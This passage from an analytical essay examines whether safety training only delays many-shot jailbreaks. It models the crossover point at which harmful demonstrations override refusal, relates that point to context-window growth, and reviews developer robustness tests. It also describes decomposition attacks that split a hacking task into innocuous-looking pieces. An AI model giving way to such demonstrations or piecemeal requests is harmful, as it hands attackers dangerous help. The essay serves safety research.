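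The bound can be far from the actual crossover, because Δ has to be small enough to hold for every demonstration. Between 64 and 128 demonstrations, the log-odds of a deceptive answer from Claude 2.0 rose by less than 0.01 per demonstration. With Δ = 0.01 and a prior of 1 in 256, the bound is about 850 demonstrations, although the measured rate reached 50% at about 128.

In Wei and colleagues' own measurements, on models from 2023, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly and then flattened as demonstrations were added. GPT-4's rate on AdvBench was 1% with 5 demonstrations, 46% with 10, 79% with 15 and 81% with 20, so the successive gains in log-odds were 4.4, 1.5 and 0.1. The rate for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rose only from 59% to 62% on HarmBench between 5 and 15 demonstrations. The theorem is consistent with this flattening, because the rate can rise only to that of the harmful component,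 which may be well below 100%. Averaging over requests of unequal difficulty would also flatten the curve.

A second experiment fits the assumptions less well. Wei and colleagues placed one refusal before the harmful demonstrations and measured how much it helped Vicuna resist the attack. The attack's success rate fell from 8% to 2% with one harmful demonstration, from 45% to 38% with five, and from 87% to 59% with ten. These are falls of 1.5, 0.3 and 1.5 in log-odds. They would have been equal if the refusal contributed a fixed amount.

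### What a stronger disposition buys

How much protection a developer gets from lowering the starting log-odds depends on how evidence accumulates. If every shot adds the same amount, starting twice as far below zero doubles the crossover point N\*. In the belief-dynamics model with δ = 0.5, the same change quadruples N\*. Under the power law with K = 0, doubling C multiplies N\* by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25.

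The table compares these laws. The middle columns give the number of demonstrations at the crossover. The last column gives the number of independent attempts, with no demonstrations, needed for an even chance of at least one unsafe answer. For the power law, C is the size of the starting log-odds, because the NLL of an unlikely answer is roughly minus its log-odds.

| Starting log-odds | Equal shots, 0.25 each | Discounted shots, γ = 1, δ = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.25 | Attempts without demonstrations |
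|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (1.8%) | 16 | 16 | 33 | 1,100 | 38 |
| −8 (1 in 3,000) | 32 | 64 | 130 | 17,700 | 2,070 |
| −16 (1 in 9 million) | 64 | 256 | 530 | 284,000 | 6.2 million |

A lower starting point protects much better against repeated attempts than against long prompts. Lowering the starting log-odds from −4 to −8 multiplies the number of attempts needed by 54, but the number of demonstrations needed by only 2 to 16. An attacker can also combine the two. Under the discounted law, 16 demonstrations raise a model from −8 to −4, after which 38 attempts give an even chance of success.

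Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that 256 demonstrations take 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that length, the 4,000-token windows of early 2023 held about 32 demonstrations, too few for most of the crossovers in the table. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 1,600, and one of 10 million holds 80,000, which is enough for every crossover except the one at 284,000 demonstrations.

Lowering the starting log-odds can't easily offset this growth. Under the discounted law, a model would have to start at −40, or about one unsafe answer in 10¹⁷, to avoid crossing over within 1,600 demonstrations, and at −283 to avoid it within 80,000. Under the power law with α = 0.25, a C of 4.4 would be enough for 1,600 demonstrations and 11.7 for 80,000. Slower learning from the demonstrations therefore protects a model far more than a low starting rate does.

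### Where the argument can fail

A floor K above 0.69 would keep the probability of the unwanted answer below 50% no matter how much context is added. In a mixture, the equivalent is a harmful component that itself complies less than half the time. Researchers have found low curves but haven't shown that any of them has such a floor. Anil and colleagues' targeted training barely changed K in Claude 2.0. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 stayed low but grew with the length of the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's curve was flat, but a floor is only one possible explanation.

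The evidence could also saturate. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to evidence that fades as a power law, but only if the total still grows without limit. If the *n*th shot contributes A·n^(−δ), this holds when δ is 1 or less, but when δ is 2 the total never exceeds 1.64·A. Forgetting also limits the total. If a model forgot demonstrations as quickly as Llama 3.1 8B forgot coin flips, and each contributed 0.5, a model that started at −6 would never get above about −2, a rate of 14%. Researchers have not observed this much forgetting with demonstrations of unsafe answers.

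Refusal might instead act as a gate, a separate check on the request that blocks an answer regardless of the demonstrations. The theorem would then fail because even the bad component would refuse some requests. Gemma-4-31B abandons the demonstrations' format when it refuses, which looks like a gate, but enough harmful demonstrations still raised its compliance. The drift that Chen and colleagues found in small models' activations may explain this, since a gate that relied on those activations would stop classifying the request as harmful.

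Finally, the model might treat a long run of bad examples as a sign of attack. Suppose it considers three hypotheses: the assistant is safe, the assistant is harmful, or someone has planted harmful answers in a safe assistant's conversation. The last two predict the demonstrations equally well, so adding more demonstrations doesn't change the odds between them. If training makes planted answers 100 times as probable as a harmful assistant, the model gives unsafe answers at most about 1% of the time, at any prompt length. The theorem doesn't apply because the well-behaved component now predicts harmful-looking text too.

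Several results fit this account. Fine-tuning on long attacks removed most of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, and written warnings almost stopped a many-shot attack on Claude 2.0. Reckless advice also influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro less in longer prompts. But none of these studies showed that the model had recognised an attack. The mechanism would also give little protection when the earlier answers really are the model's own, as in a long conversation that has gradually drifted.

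### What developers measure now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of the model without its production safeguards. To check whether the training generalises, OpenAI used an attacker model that had not helped generate Astra's training data for half the prompts in its fixed test sets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's log-odds of failing to refuse are therefore 2.0 lower. Some of this gap may reflect the choice of prompts, since OpenAI designed the fixed sets in the system card to defeat earlier models.

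The gain was larger for prompt injection. On OpenAI's internal test of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, the defence rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which lowered the log-odds of failure by 2.9. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 curated attacks to test a version of Astra with its safeguards enabled. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

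In OpenAI's multi-turn test, attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. These results are evidence about the last column of the earlier table, but they can't show how Astra's log-odds change as the number of demonstrations in a prompt grows.

A newer model can start from a higher rate of harmful responses than its predecessor. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests, compared with 3.06% for its predecessor, Fable 5, a rise of 0.6 in log-odds. Anthropic also tested both models with simulated users who gradually steered a conversation towards harm. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

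A newer model can be more susceptible to context even if it is safer in other ways. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, which are words placed at the start of the model's own reply.

Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a model has an advantage in conversation because its refusals normally stay in the context and make later refusals more likely. Another of Anthropic's tests removes this advantage by letting an automated attacker return to an earlier point in the conversation, which erases the refusals since then. The attacker can make up to 400 calls. Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, was about as robust as Fable 5 on the test's cybersecurity tasks.

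*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a large evaluation by outside researchers, tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A wide range of requests and attacks helps find weaknesses, but a dose-response curve requires the same attack at several lengths.

Developers also add classifiers that can block a request or an answer after the model's own refusal has failed, so the whole system's crossover point differs from the model's. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information from the safeguarded Fable 5.1 on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These classifiers may also have trouble with long contexts, a problem that *LongGuard* (2026) studies.

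Some attackers can reach their goal without overriding a model's safety training. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, its testers split a hacking task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and the model helped with the pieces. Four of those sessions led to a working exploit, always with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. No formula for when context overrides safety training would have predicted these cases, because the model never did anything it was trained to refuse.

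### A delay or a barrier?

The argument that safety training only delays in-context override is based on older models. Their harmful responses kept becoming more likely as demonstrations were added. Extra safety training lowered the initial likelihood more than it slowed the increase, and context windows grew too quickly for that lower starting point to compensate. If current models learn from demonstrations in the same way, their better scores on short prompts mean only that an attacker needs a longer prompt.

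The evidence for a barrier is a set of curves that barely rise as demonstrations are added. Ackerman and Panickssery produced some by fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B has one, and several recent models showed no increase in misaligned answers after examples of reckless advice. A lower starting point alone can't easily explain these results. But none of these tests used more than 128 demonstrations, and Ackerman and Panickssery expected some attacks to start working again in longer prompts.

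The evidence best supports an intermediate view, in which training that only makes unsafe answers rarer increases the number of demonstrations needed to override it, but training that changes what the model infers from the demonstrations can prevent them from overriding it at all. Researchers have confirmed the stronger protection only over fairly short ranges of demonstration counts. Astra's gains on attacks from unfamiliar attackers suggest that it learned more than a list of known prompts, but they don't show which kind of protection it has against several thousand demonstrations.

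The barrier needs to be higher when the attacker has more to gain. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks and found that they reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A successful override of a stronger model therefore gives the attacker nearly all of its abilities. A crossover at 5,000 demonstrations would be ample protection against insults, since few people would go to that much trouble to get one. But someone seeking help with a weapon, who would need to succeed only once, might well fill a 10-million-token window.
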